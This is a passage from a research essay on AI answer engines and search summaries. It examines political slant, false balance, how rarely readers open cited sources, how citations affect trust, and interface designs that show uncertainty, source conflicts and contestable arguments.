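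These results are compatible with Anthropic's scores. A model can help a conservative and a liberal equally well when each asks for an argument, and still argue only one side when a question is neutral. The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for two positions, and it tested the models through developer interfaces, not the consumer products. But Gemini included both sides within the same limit, so the limit does not explain the differences between models.

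Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a much larger study, came to a different conclusion about GPT. It covers 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues before Sweden's election. The researchers classed each text as positive, negative or neutral towards a proposal and compared it with the parties' positions. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. The two studies did not test all the same models, and the Swedish one used 77 writing tasks instead of short answers. A position that counts as left-wing in the United States may also be in the middle in Sweden, so a verdict of "balanced" depends on the scale used.

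A prompt's wording alone can also make an answer one-sided. When prompts in *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked for a yes or no, between 0 and 11 percent of answers contained balanced reasoning, depending on the condition, and most conditions had none. The models often avoided a plain yes or no on abortion and LGBT rights, perhaps because developers had trained them to be careful on these topics. On other matters of opinion, they tended to give only the arguments that supported their answer.

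Two people who ask the same question may also get different slants. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, reports on 160 American ChatGPT users who put the same election questions to their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift. ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, since sources and tone hardly differed. A reader would have trouble noticing it without a second account to compare. The results are preliminary, and two language models scored the slant.

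An answer can also present a partisan source as a neutral one. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard collected 168 election answers from seven chatbots and found that 81 cited at least one politically linked site that looks like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it has an interest in the finding. Even so, an answer that quotes two such sites from opposing camps would pass every test of balance described here, even if it didn't tell readers that the sites are partisan.

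### Lost hedges and separate sources

Readers can also miss a dispute because the answer sounds too sure. Huang and colleagues found in *Answer Bubbles* that answers written with web search hedge less than answers from memory. Compared with GPT without search, GPT with search hedged 40 percent less and AI Overviews 60 percent less, but Perplexity only 13 percent less. The ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49 in GPT with search and AI Overviews.

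Some of this loss of hedging may be an improvement. The study's queries come from a Google collection of about 2018 and are mostly plain factual questions. A model has good reason to write "probably" when it recalls a date from memory, but less reason when it has just read the date on a reliable page. Where the evidence is firm, an answer with fewer hedges is more accurate. The study also compared different models, since Google's Overviews run on Gemini and the baseline was a GPT model. It did not measure the loss of hedges that the cited pages themselves contain, which is the loss that matters for contestability.

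Another of its results suggests such a loss. The summaries drew more heavily on pages with many words expressing certainty or cause, such as "definitely" and "therefore", and two to three percentage points less on highly subjective pages. An engine that did this would lean towards the more assertive side of a dispute even if it retrieved pages from both sides. Huang and colleagues did not measure political slant, so this is only an inference.

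The engines also cite different parts of the web. The 100 sites that GPT with search cited most often and the equivalent list for AI Overviews had about 39 sites in common (a similarity of 0.24, where 1 means identical lists). AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results shared about 81. For Grossman and colleagues' debate questions, an average of only 10 percent of the pages that Gemini or an Overview cited were cited by both. Two people who ask different engines about a controversy may therefore read answers based on almost entirely different pages.

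### Open disputes and settled questions

The tests above mostly treat balance as the goal, but on a settled question balance can mislead by presenting an established finding and its fringe rejection as similarly credible. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) cites science communication research warning that this false balance weakens the public's sense that a consensus exists.

Under Anthropic's guideline, Claude should try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and should stay factually accurate on every topic. This is reasonable, but many questions combine a settled part with an open one. For example, Grossman and colleagues asked whether people should eat less meat to limit global warming. It is settled that livestock produce greenhouse gases, but people reasonably disagree about whether governments should restrict meat. A good answer would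 state the first as fact and give both sides of the second. DeepTRACE's scoring cannot account for this distinction, and would count an answer that only corrected a false premise as one-sided.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a different standard for controversial topics, called "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. The standard has the advantage of letting people on each side judge the answer, instead of a language model counting sentences. However, it works only after someone has decided that a topic is controversial. If it were applied to vaccine safety, vaccine opponents would have to approve of the answer at the same rate as doctors.

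An engine can get that prior decision wrong in either direction. While the hydrologists and the dam company still disagree about the Ostrel Dam, an answer that gives only 40 percent hides a real dispute. If independent reviews later confirmed 15 percent, an answer that still gave "between 15 and 40 percent" would mislead readers. Whether to give one figure or both depends on the current evidence, which the engine has to judge from the pages it retrieves.

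Cheon tested whether users can push a model into false balance by expressing doubt. Cheon collected 135,000 responses from three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, varying the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical. None of the models switched to a "both sides" answer. On climate, Llama used almost three times as many phrases asserting the consensus when the user was sceptical. Qwen's increase was smaller and it softened its tone, while Mistral barely reacted.

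Over five turns of increasing scepticism about climate, Llama rebutted myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly, by 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 3. When a sceptical user repeated myths about vaccines, however, its rebuttals became weaker. All three models are far smaller than those behind today's leading answer engines, and none searched the web, so the study is weak evidence about how current products treat a sceptical user.

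## Whether readers check the sources

An answer that gives one side of a dispute may still link to a page that gives the other. The link protects a reader who opens it, and may protect others if that reader gets the answer corrected. Few people open the links, so protecting everyone else depends on whether those few are enough to get answers corrected.

### What people do after seeing an AI Overview

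The best-known figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025). Pew used the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software and who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. In April, Pew ran each search again to see its results page. It inferred what people had done after each search from the time and address of the next page they visited.

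| What people did after a Google search | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew saw the results pages weeks after its panel did, and the same query does not always produce an Overview. Sielinski cites a study in which Overviews appeared inconsistently for 33 percent of repeated queries. Pew therefore probably misclassified some searches as having or lacking an Overview, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they were. Pew also recorded only the first three sources in each summary, so it missed clicks on any others. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the regular results, Pew counted every click on it as a click in the summary.

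The two columns also contain different kinds of searches. Overviews appeared for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word, compared with 18 percent overall, and someone who asks a question may only want a quick fact. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the Pew data to allow for the wording of each query and each person's habits. For keyword searches, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when there was an Overview, though the gap narrowed as queries got longer. The researchers do not claim that Overviews caused the difference.

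### An experiment that removed the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomized experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They paid 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 people, the extension deleted every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

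Google produced an Overview for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, and people whose extension had deleted it made 0.61, so the Overview cut clicks by 38 percent. The share of searches with no outside click was 72 percent with the Overview and 54 percent without it. On searches where Google produced no Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is strong evidence that the deletion caused the difference. Over all searches, outside clicks were about 19 percent lower in the group that saw Google as usual.

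The loss came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80 percent of them appeared. It is a net loss because the count includes clicks on links inside the Overview. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen wrote that those links received about 8 percent of all clicks. If that means clicks on pages with an Overview, it is about three clicks per 100 searches, which is more than Pew found but still very few.

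A revised version of the paper, described in Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, puts the drop in clicks at 39.8 percent. After two weeks, Agarwal and Sen switched the groups, and clicking fell among people who started seeing Overviews and rose among those who stopped seeing them. The loss was concentrated in searches for information rather than searches for a particular site or a purchase.

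People with and without Overviews gave Google almost identical ratings, around 4 out of 5, for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. This is limited evidence that Overviews have no benefit, because the survey asked about Google as a whole and more than half of the searches would have had no Overview in either group. Saving a few seconds on the rest might not change anyone's rating. The participants were also paid volunteers from the research site Prolific, and the extension did not cover phones.

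### Google's reply on the number and quality of clicks

Google disputes that its AI features are taking visitors away from websites. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, published in August 2025, Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote that total clicks to websites from ordinary results had been "relatively stable" over the year. Reid (2025) also says that people are searching more and that Google now sends slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back. She attributes reports of steep declines to flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that came before the AI features. She gives no figures for any of this. According to MediaPost, Google responded to Pew by saying it had direct evidence that people prefer Search with Overviews. MediaPost also quotes an earlier claim that Overviews increase use of Google by more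 than 10 percent for the kinds of queries that show them.

The experiment cannot rule out that 10 percent increase in searches. People without Overviews averaged about five fewer searches than the control group's 98, with a margin of error of about 17. Even with 10 percent more searches, 38 percent fewer clicks per search would leave 68 percent of the original clicks (1.10 × 0.62). Google's total clicks could still have held steady because they include every kind of search, but checking that would require Google's own logs.

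The claim about click quality held up less well. Reid has said that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page for a quick fact and leaves (Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). If so, the extra clicks made by people without Overviews should have been mostly bounces. But in the revised paper, in both groups, about four in ten clicks led back to the results page and about 18 percent of visits ended within ten seconds. Time spent on the sites did not differ measurably.

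Neither side's figures directly measure whether readers check sources. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, points out that a missing click may mean the person read the answer and was satisfied. Someone who asks for the date of the next full moon has little reason to open a source. Most people who click an ordinary result are also looking for an answer rather than verifying one, but they land on a page with a publisher's name, usually a date, and any caveats the author included. Overviews make that incidental contact with the source less common.

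### How often people check in studies of chatbots

Studies of chatbots report higher checking rates, but they often use a looser measure of checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25 percent of the time on every system tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Satisfaction remained high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

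*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants hovered over a citation in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8 percent. Hovering showed only the web address. People probably check more in a study than they would at home, because they know they are being studied.

### Citations as signals of trust

Readers may judge an answer by its citations without opening them. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews led by Northwestern University researchers with 20 people who get news from AI tools. Participants said they scanned the citations for outlets such as *The New York Times* or CNN, often without clicking. Some called this a "transitive property", meaning that if they trust CNN, they can trust an answer that cites it. All 20 preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher,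 although they knew the answers were imperfect and still turned to established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories. The sample is too small to show how common it is to judge answers by their citations.

The shortcut of looking for a familiar outlet would work if the outlet had reliably said what the answer attributes to it. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini credited several statements to CBC News without listing any CBC source, an error that would have led a reader using this shortcut to trust the answer more.

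Experiments confirm that citations raise trust, but they differ on whether bad citations raise trust as much as good ones. Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. For some people, the citations were web pages that a search had found for the answer. For others, they were pages taken at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

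When people hovered over random citations, their average rating was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the benefit of having citations. But people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check its citations, so their earlier doubt could explain the low rating.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults, who read answers taken from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Both effects are small, but the gain in trust is about twice the gain from presenting the same text as ordinary search results (0.04 points).

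Li and Aral also report that broken or irrelevant references raised trust as much as valid ones, which seems to contradict Ding and colleagues. The results probably differ because Li and Aral replaced only one link in each altered answer, while Ding and colleagues replaced every citation. A person could click two good links in Li and Aral's version and never see the bad one. Their result is therefore good evidence that readers miss a single bad citation among good ones, which is the usual situation in real answers, but weaker evidence that readers would accept a list made up entirely of bad ones. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each answer. They looked hardest at their first answer, but the researchers found no sign that people whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer less.

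### Whether summaries change opinions

A reader who doesn't look past the summary may also adopt its position. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. About 400 people saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that gave only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summary from the results on the page, so it added no information.

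Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table gives the average shift towards the summary's position, compared with people who saw no summary. The figure in parentheses is the shift in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (0.09) | 0.35 (0.21) |
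| Views on policy | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.34 (0.23) |

A shift of 0.25 standard deviations moves an average person to about the 60th percentile of the group that got no summary. The shifts in intention and policy views after a benefits summary were small enough to be due to chance, so the paper's finding on policy comes mainly from the harms summaries. Benefits summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic.

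Placement had a detectable effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy views. A harms summary at the top of the page moved attitudes 0.26 points further than one in the middle. The equivalent difference for a benefits summary was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance.

None of the experiment's conditions tested a warning. The nearest evidence is from Li and Aral, who showed one group Google's explanation of how its AI search works, including its drawbacks. On average, the explanation changed neither trust nor willingness to share, but it made people with less education more willing to share the answers. The explanation also contained reassurance about the quality of Google's sources, so a warning without that reassurance might work better.

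The summaries were deliberately one-sided, and participants could not click on the results, whose web addresses were invented. Xu, Dash and colleagues measured opinions straight afterwards, so the shifts may fade. Still, opinions shifted even though the opposing arguments were on the same page and people spent about as long reading it with a summary as without one.

### Whether a few checkers are enough

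Defenders of answer engines can reply that few readers ever checked footnotes, and the evidence mostly supports them. Pew found that even on search pages without an AI summary, users clicked a result in only 15 percent of visits. Most peer reviewers in the *GhostCite* survey said they did not examine references thoroughly. Footnotes were still useful because critics and rivals could follow them, and authors knew it. On this view, journalists, competitors and automated auditors can check AI answers in the same way.

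Arithmetic partly supports the argument. The formula for the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim also gives the chance that at least one reader checks, if the chance that a reader checks replaces the chance that a claim fails. At Pew's rate of 1 percent, an answer that 300 people see has a 95 percent chance that someone opens a source. But if one in ten people who open a source compares it with the claim, the answer needs about 3,000 readers for a 95 percent chance that someone makes the comparison. An answer about a small company or a private person may have ten readers, and the chance that any of them compares it with a source is then 1 percent. A few checkers can therefore protect readers of popular answers, but they offer very little protection to the people about whom accurate pages are hardest to find.

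The formula also assumes that everyone sees the same answer, as readers of a printed book do. An answer engine may cite different pages each time, though its text may vary less than its citations. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, collected 2.8 million search results and found that AI answers had less variety than traditional results in every category of information. A journalist who finds a false claim in one answer may therefore have found a claim that many other readers also saw, even if they were shown different links.

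Automated audits, such as the one Xu and colleagues at Washington University ran on Overviews, can check far more claims than people can. But that audit measured how often claims were unsupported, and readers of an Overview aren't shown which sentences failed. A company can use such a rate to improve its product, and publishing the rate may pressure the company to do so. The rate does not help someone who has already acted on a wrong answer, such as the customers who cancelled their contracts with Wolf River Electric.

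The errors that checkers find also have to be made known to other readers. A correction on Wikipedia does this, but a private report to an answer engine may not. The best evidence for the argument that a few checkers are enough is that chatbots made far fewer mistakes after Full Fact published its fact checks, though the fact checks may not explain all of the improvement.

Fewer clicks may also leave fewer people to check claims. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. Agarwal and Sen note that this estimate comes from comparing English articles with versions in other languages, so other events at the time could have contributed to the drop. If the estimate is roughly right, Wikipedia is losing some of the readers who might become editors. News publishers that lose visitors have less money to pay the journalists who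 would notice a misquotation.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would collect several hundred answers to popular and obscure questions, each with a confirmed false or unsupported claim. They would report a random half to the companies and publish corrections for some of those. They would then ask the same questions every week, in the original wording and in others. If a few people checking sources is enough to get errors fixed, the reported errors should disappear much faster than the unreported ones, for obscure questions as well as popular ones, and should not return when the wording changes. If both groups of errors disappear at the same rate, the checkers are making no difference, and readers can rely only on the links they open themselves.

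The remaining question is how many people see a wrong answer before it changes, which the companies could answer from their logs. The logs could also show whether people open sources more often for medical or financial questions than for trivia. An average click rate of 1 percent would be much less worrying if most of those clicks came when a mistake would do serious harm.

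## Designs that show doubt and disagreement

Few readers open the links, so an answer protects more of them if it shows doubts and disputes in its own text. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the EBU and the BBC published with their study of news answers, calls for answers that are accurate, give the context readers need, separate opinion from fact, and cite sources for their key claims. That context includes the important points of view and how certain each statement is.

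The toolkit lists 38 ways an AI answer can fall short, with examples from the study. Copilot used an article about a radio debate on China's exports and reported only one of the two sides. It also presented as fact the White House's account of how it had calculated tariffs, which several economists had refuted. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that scientists analysed in 2024. It omitted that the source had enough data to judge only 29 of them, which made the share of intensified events look like 11 percent instead of 86 percent. The toolkit counts as failures both missing viewpoints and false balance that hides how strong each side's case is.

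By this standard, an answer about the invented Ostrel Dam might read, "The company that runs the dam estimated that by 2019 it had cut flood damage by about 40 percent. Two hydrologists put the reduction closer to 15 percent," with a link to each source. That is about three times as long as the engine's flat sentence. None of the 38 failures concerns what happens after a reader reports an error, so the toolkit covers provenance and visible disagreement but not correction.

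### Wording and colour

The simplest way to show doubt is to put a phrase before the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent after "I would say it's", 68 percent after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent after "I am certain it's". The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. Similar phrases can have different effects. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

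People evidently respond to these phrases, but models don't use them reliably. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reviews research showing that models writing in English are less accurate when they use words of certainty. The paper links overconfidence partly to training on people's preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain.

Colour can mark doubt about a single word or number. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, using a search tool built on GPT-3. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group saw answers without colour. For a second group, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. A third group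 saw the same red marks, with the other measurements in green.

The first two choices were easy. On the third, the tool tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the better car look worse. Of the people who saw plain answers, 26 percent chose correctly, compared with 53 percent of those who saw red marks and 58 percent of those who saw both colours. The colours worked by prompting people to search again. Among people who had typed the whole comparison as one query, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 without. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not fall significantly.

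The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third task, so that the low-confidence warning would mostly coincide with wrong answers. Even so, more than 40 percent of the people shown the colours chose the wrong car. In the team's earlier experiment, which used a different model, 93 percent of people with ordinary search results got the hard question right.

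Villavicencio and colleagues used the uncertainty scores that current methods produce. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. The first group saw no sign of uncertainty, and the second saw one score for the whole answer. The third saw uncertain words shaded red, and the fourth saw a diagram of the main claim and the reasons for and against it, each with its own score. Everyone could open links or search the web before answering.

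Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. The diagram cut link-clicking from 56 to 32 percent and web searches from 34 to 25 percent. One participant who saw the diagram skipped the checks because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The sizes of the effects on clicking are uncertain, since one of the paper's margins of error for link clicks extends past 100 percent. All four groups answered between 62 and 66 percent of the questions correctly, so none of the displays measurably improved accuracy.

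The two experiments' results probably differ because the usefulness of a display depends on the accuracy of the estimate behind it. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the engine highlights 15. If 8 of the highlighted claims are false, a reader who checks all 15 finds most of the errors, and only 2 of the other 85 claims (2 percent) are wrong. If only 2 of the highlighted claims are false, 8 of the other 85 (9 percent) are wrong. That is almost the rate for the whole answer, but the highlighting gives the reader a reason to trust those claims. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring short passages, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked.

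An engine can estimate its uncertainty from the probability the model gave each word, from a score the model gives itself, or from how much the answer changes when the model answers again. *SpanUQ* reports that the last method gives its lowest uncertainty to errors the model repeats confidently every time. All three methods measure the model's uncertainty, not the state of the evidence. If the engine has retrieved the encyclopedia's sentence about the Ostrel Dam, the model will probably copy "40 percent" with high probability in every run. The hydrologists' objection cannot raise the estimated uncertainty if the engine never retrieved the page it is on.

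### Answers that depend on why the sources conflict

Disagreement among the pages an engine retrieves is better evidence of a dispute than the model's own doubt. The right response depends on why the pages disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google Research, sorts conflicts by cause and defines a suitable kind of answer for each. Its benchmark has 458 questions with an average of nine Google results each. Two annotators labelled every question and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

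One of the questions is "How many people have been on the International Space Station?" An engine that follows the method handles it like this:

1. It retrieves the pages. One gives 258 people as of May 2022, another gives "over 260" without a date, and a third gives 279 as of March 2024.
2. A model reads the question and the pages and decides why they differ. Here the number has grown, so some pages are out of date.
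3. The engine adds that label to the writing model's instructions, along with the matching advice, which is to give the latest figure and mention older ones only as older.
4. The model writes that 279 people had visited by March 2024, and that earlier counts were lower.

One of the faulty answers in the study gave the number as 258 and then added that other sources put it above 260, as if the sources disagreed about a fact. An answer can also hide a real dispute. One answer to a question about where the hot dog originated covered only the Chicago-style version, although Frankfurt and Vienna both claim the original sausage.

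The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its slower "thinking" mode, wrote the right kind of answer. An LLM judge scored the answers and agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples.

| Why the pages differ | Questions | What the answer should do | Ordinary prompt | Model guesses the cause first | Model is told the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not really differ | 161 | Answer directly, without hedging | 78% | 75% | 90% |
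| Several answers are correct | 115 | Combine them, not as a debate | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | 115 | Set out each view neutrally | 36% | 73% | 88% |
| Some pages are out of date (62) or wrong (5) | 67 | Give the current, correct answer | 74% | 76% | 80% |

The method helped most on real disputes, where it raised the model's score by 37 points. Ordinary answers to these questions often gave a single view or leaned heavily towards one. But guessing the cause first also lowered the score by about 4 points on questions with no conflict, where many of the faulty answers hedged or offered alternatives that did not exist. This loss is only about six questions and could be chance. If it is real, the method would do more harm than good wherever undisputed questions were more than ten times as common as disputed ones. Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely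 to produce conflicts, so their mix does not show how common disputes are in real searches.

Newer work suggests that the benefit is smaller. In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with 406 of the questions in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* They again used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write and judge the answers, but turned off its thinking mode. With an ordinary prompt, 82 percent of its answers to disputed questions were of the right kind, compared with 36 percent in the original test. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that their judge was more lenient, so the original 36 percent may reflect strict judging as much as bad answers.

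| Share of all answers of the right kind | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge: Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash guesses the cause | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| Model is told the cause | 95.3% | 96.8% |

A correct label improved the answers under both judges. A guessed label helped under one judge and made no significant difference under the other. The guesses are often wrong, since even the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the cause in only 70 percent of cases. Speed and cost are smaller obstacles. Gemini 3.8 Flash took about two seconds per question and cost $3.65 per thousand questions. Small specialised classifiers took less than a second and cost at most 41 cents per thousand, and the best were nearly as accurate as Gemini.

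Cattan and colleagues want a neutral summary of every real dispute, but in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), Zhang, Ma and colleagues argue that scientific disputes often call for a judgement. Each of their 3,602 questions comes with up to four abstracts of medical papers. Where findings conflict and the abstracts do not explain why, they want the answer to give the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings as limitations. For example, rat studies gave conflicting results on whether a heart hormone called ANP stimulates or inhibits the release of renin, an enzyme involved in blood pressure, and the reviewers judged inhibition to be better supported.

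On such questions, eight models matched the reviewers' conclusion only 4 to 34 percent of the time, even when the researchers told them that the conflict was real and how to handle it. An automated analysis attributed 69 percent of the failures to refusing to commit to any main conclusion. Some of this caution may be sensible, because the models saw only abstracts. When the stronger models failed, they tended to choose a conclusion that had support in the abstracts but was not the one the reviewers preferred. Experts who saw the full papers might disagree as well. Still, a reader who asks a medical question and gets a list of opposing studies has to weigh them without the skills to do so.

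An answer that takes a position and names the opposing evidence is easier to contest than a bare verdict or a bare list of views, because the reader learns what the evidence favours and what to look up. This design also fits the toolkit's requirement to show the relative strength of each side. The engine should take a position or stay neutral depending on whether the question is about evidence or values, so it needs to sort disputes more finely than Cattan's single category does.

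### Arguments that a reader can change

A third design turns the answer into a list of arguments with numbers attached, so that a reader can change one and see whether the verdict changes. The main research system comes from Imperial College London. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model write one argument for a claim and one against it. The model scores the strength of each from 0 to 1 and also gives its own starting confidence in the claim, *b*. A fixed formula then computes the verdict:

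If the supporting argument is stronger: verdict = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (support − attack)

If the attacking argument is stronger: verdict = *b* − *b* × (attack − support)

The system labels the claim true if the verdict is above 0.5. Other arguments can support or attack each argument, and the system then applies the formula from the bottom of the tree up.

One of the paper's claims is "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain." The supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, scored 0.85. The attacking argument, which appeals to the lack of precise historical records, scored 0.70. If *b* is a neutral 0.5, the verdict is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.575, which counts as true. Suppose a reader objects that controversy is weak evidence of a ban and lowers the supporting argument's score to 0.60. The attacking argument is now stronger, so the verdict falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.45,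 which counts as false.

But the paper reports a verdict of 0.75 for this claim, so the model must have started with a confidence of about 0.71. The reader's change then lowers the verdict only to 0.64, and the claim is still judged true. To overturn the verdict, the reader would have to cut the supporting argument to about 0.40. The model's initial confidence can therefore outweigh the arguments shown to the reader, and the model gives no reasons or source for it.

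Starting from a neutral 0.5 would remove this problem but lower accuracy. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85 percent of the time when it answered directly, 83 percent with arguments and its own starting confidence, and 74 percent with arguments and a neutral start. Designers thus have to choose between a verdict that readers can overturn more easily and one that is right more often.

The formula does guarantee that strengthening an argument for the claim never lowers the verdict and strengthening one against it never raises the verdict. In the paper's example, a user noticed fallacious reasoning in an argument against the claim and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changed the label from false to true. A user can also object to a step in an ordinary chatbot's reasoning, but has no guarantee of how the objection will affect the answer.

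Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) turned the method into a public website in *ArgLLM-App*. Users can change scores, add arguments and upload documents for the model to draw on. The site handles only yes-or-no questions and limits the tree to two levels to avoid overloading users.

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to open-ended chat. In its demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth peer-review request this month, and the system scores the case for accepting at 40 percent. The researcher raises the score for having time to do it from 0.60 to 0.90, and the figure rises to 52 percent. After the researcher submits the change with a note, the model accepts it, drops an objection that the note answers, and redraws the map with a score of 63 percent. The model can also refuse an edit, but must then justify its original map. Users cannot directly edit the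 main claim's score.

Writing answers this way mostly preserved accuracy. Across three sets of questions and two models, accuracy was usually within a few points of that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the largest losses were about five points. But Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that the map shows the reasoning the model writes out, not the computation that produced the answer. They also have not yet tested whether maps help people notice errors. The closest thing to such a test is the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, which used a diagram with the structure that Freedman and colleagues designed. People who saw the diagram checked fewer outside sources and were no more accurate. However, they could not change the scores, and editing might engage people more than looking.

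In the basic method, the arguments also come from the model's memory, so they have no provenance. A related system, ArgRAG, builds its arguments from retrieved documents instead, according to *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026). For the dam, ArgRAG could in principle show the company's report as support and the hydrologists' article as an attack, with a link to each.

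A challenge usually affects only the person who makes it. If a reader persuades the system that the dam's benefit is closer to 15 percent, the next person to ask may still get 40. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) proposes "global" contestability, in which people contest the model behind many decisions instead of a single output. A challenge would then work more like an edit on Wikipedia, but the system would also face Wikipedia's problem of deciding whose edits count.

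### Varied sources and several models

Every design so far depends on the engine having retrieved the other side. Search engines can favour variety with a technique called maximal marginal relevance, which dates from the 1990s. It picks pages one at a time, and gives each candidate this score:

Score = *w* × relevance to the question − (1 − *w*) × similarity to the closest page already picked

Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the engine has already picked the dam company's report. A news story that repeats the report has a relevance of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.95, so it scores −0.025. The hydrologists' article has a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.50, so it scores 0.10. The engine picks the hydrologists' article, although the news story is more relevant.

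The weakness is that similarity usually compares subject and wording, not the position a page takes. An article that disputes the company's report may look almost as redundant as a copy of it, while an article about the dam's fish looks new. An engine could instead search separately for evidence on each side. One of the collections behind the Google benchmark pairs yes-or-no questions with pages that support each answer. If the question is settled, though, the engine may find a fringe page and present it as one side of an open debate.

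Goyal and colleagues recommend varied retrieval for Reddit Answers. They cite research showing that when sites rank comments by popularity, repetitive majority views fill the top spots. Their audit did not test a remedy, and even with varied retrieval, a model can omit a minority view when it writes the summary.

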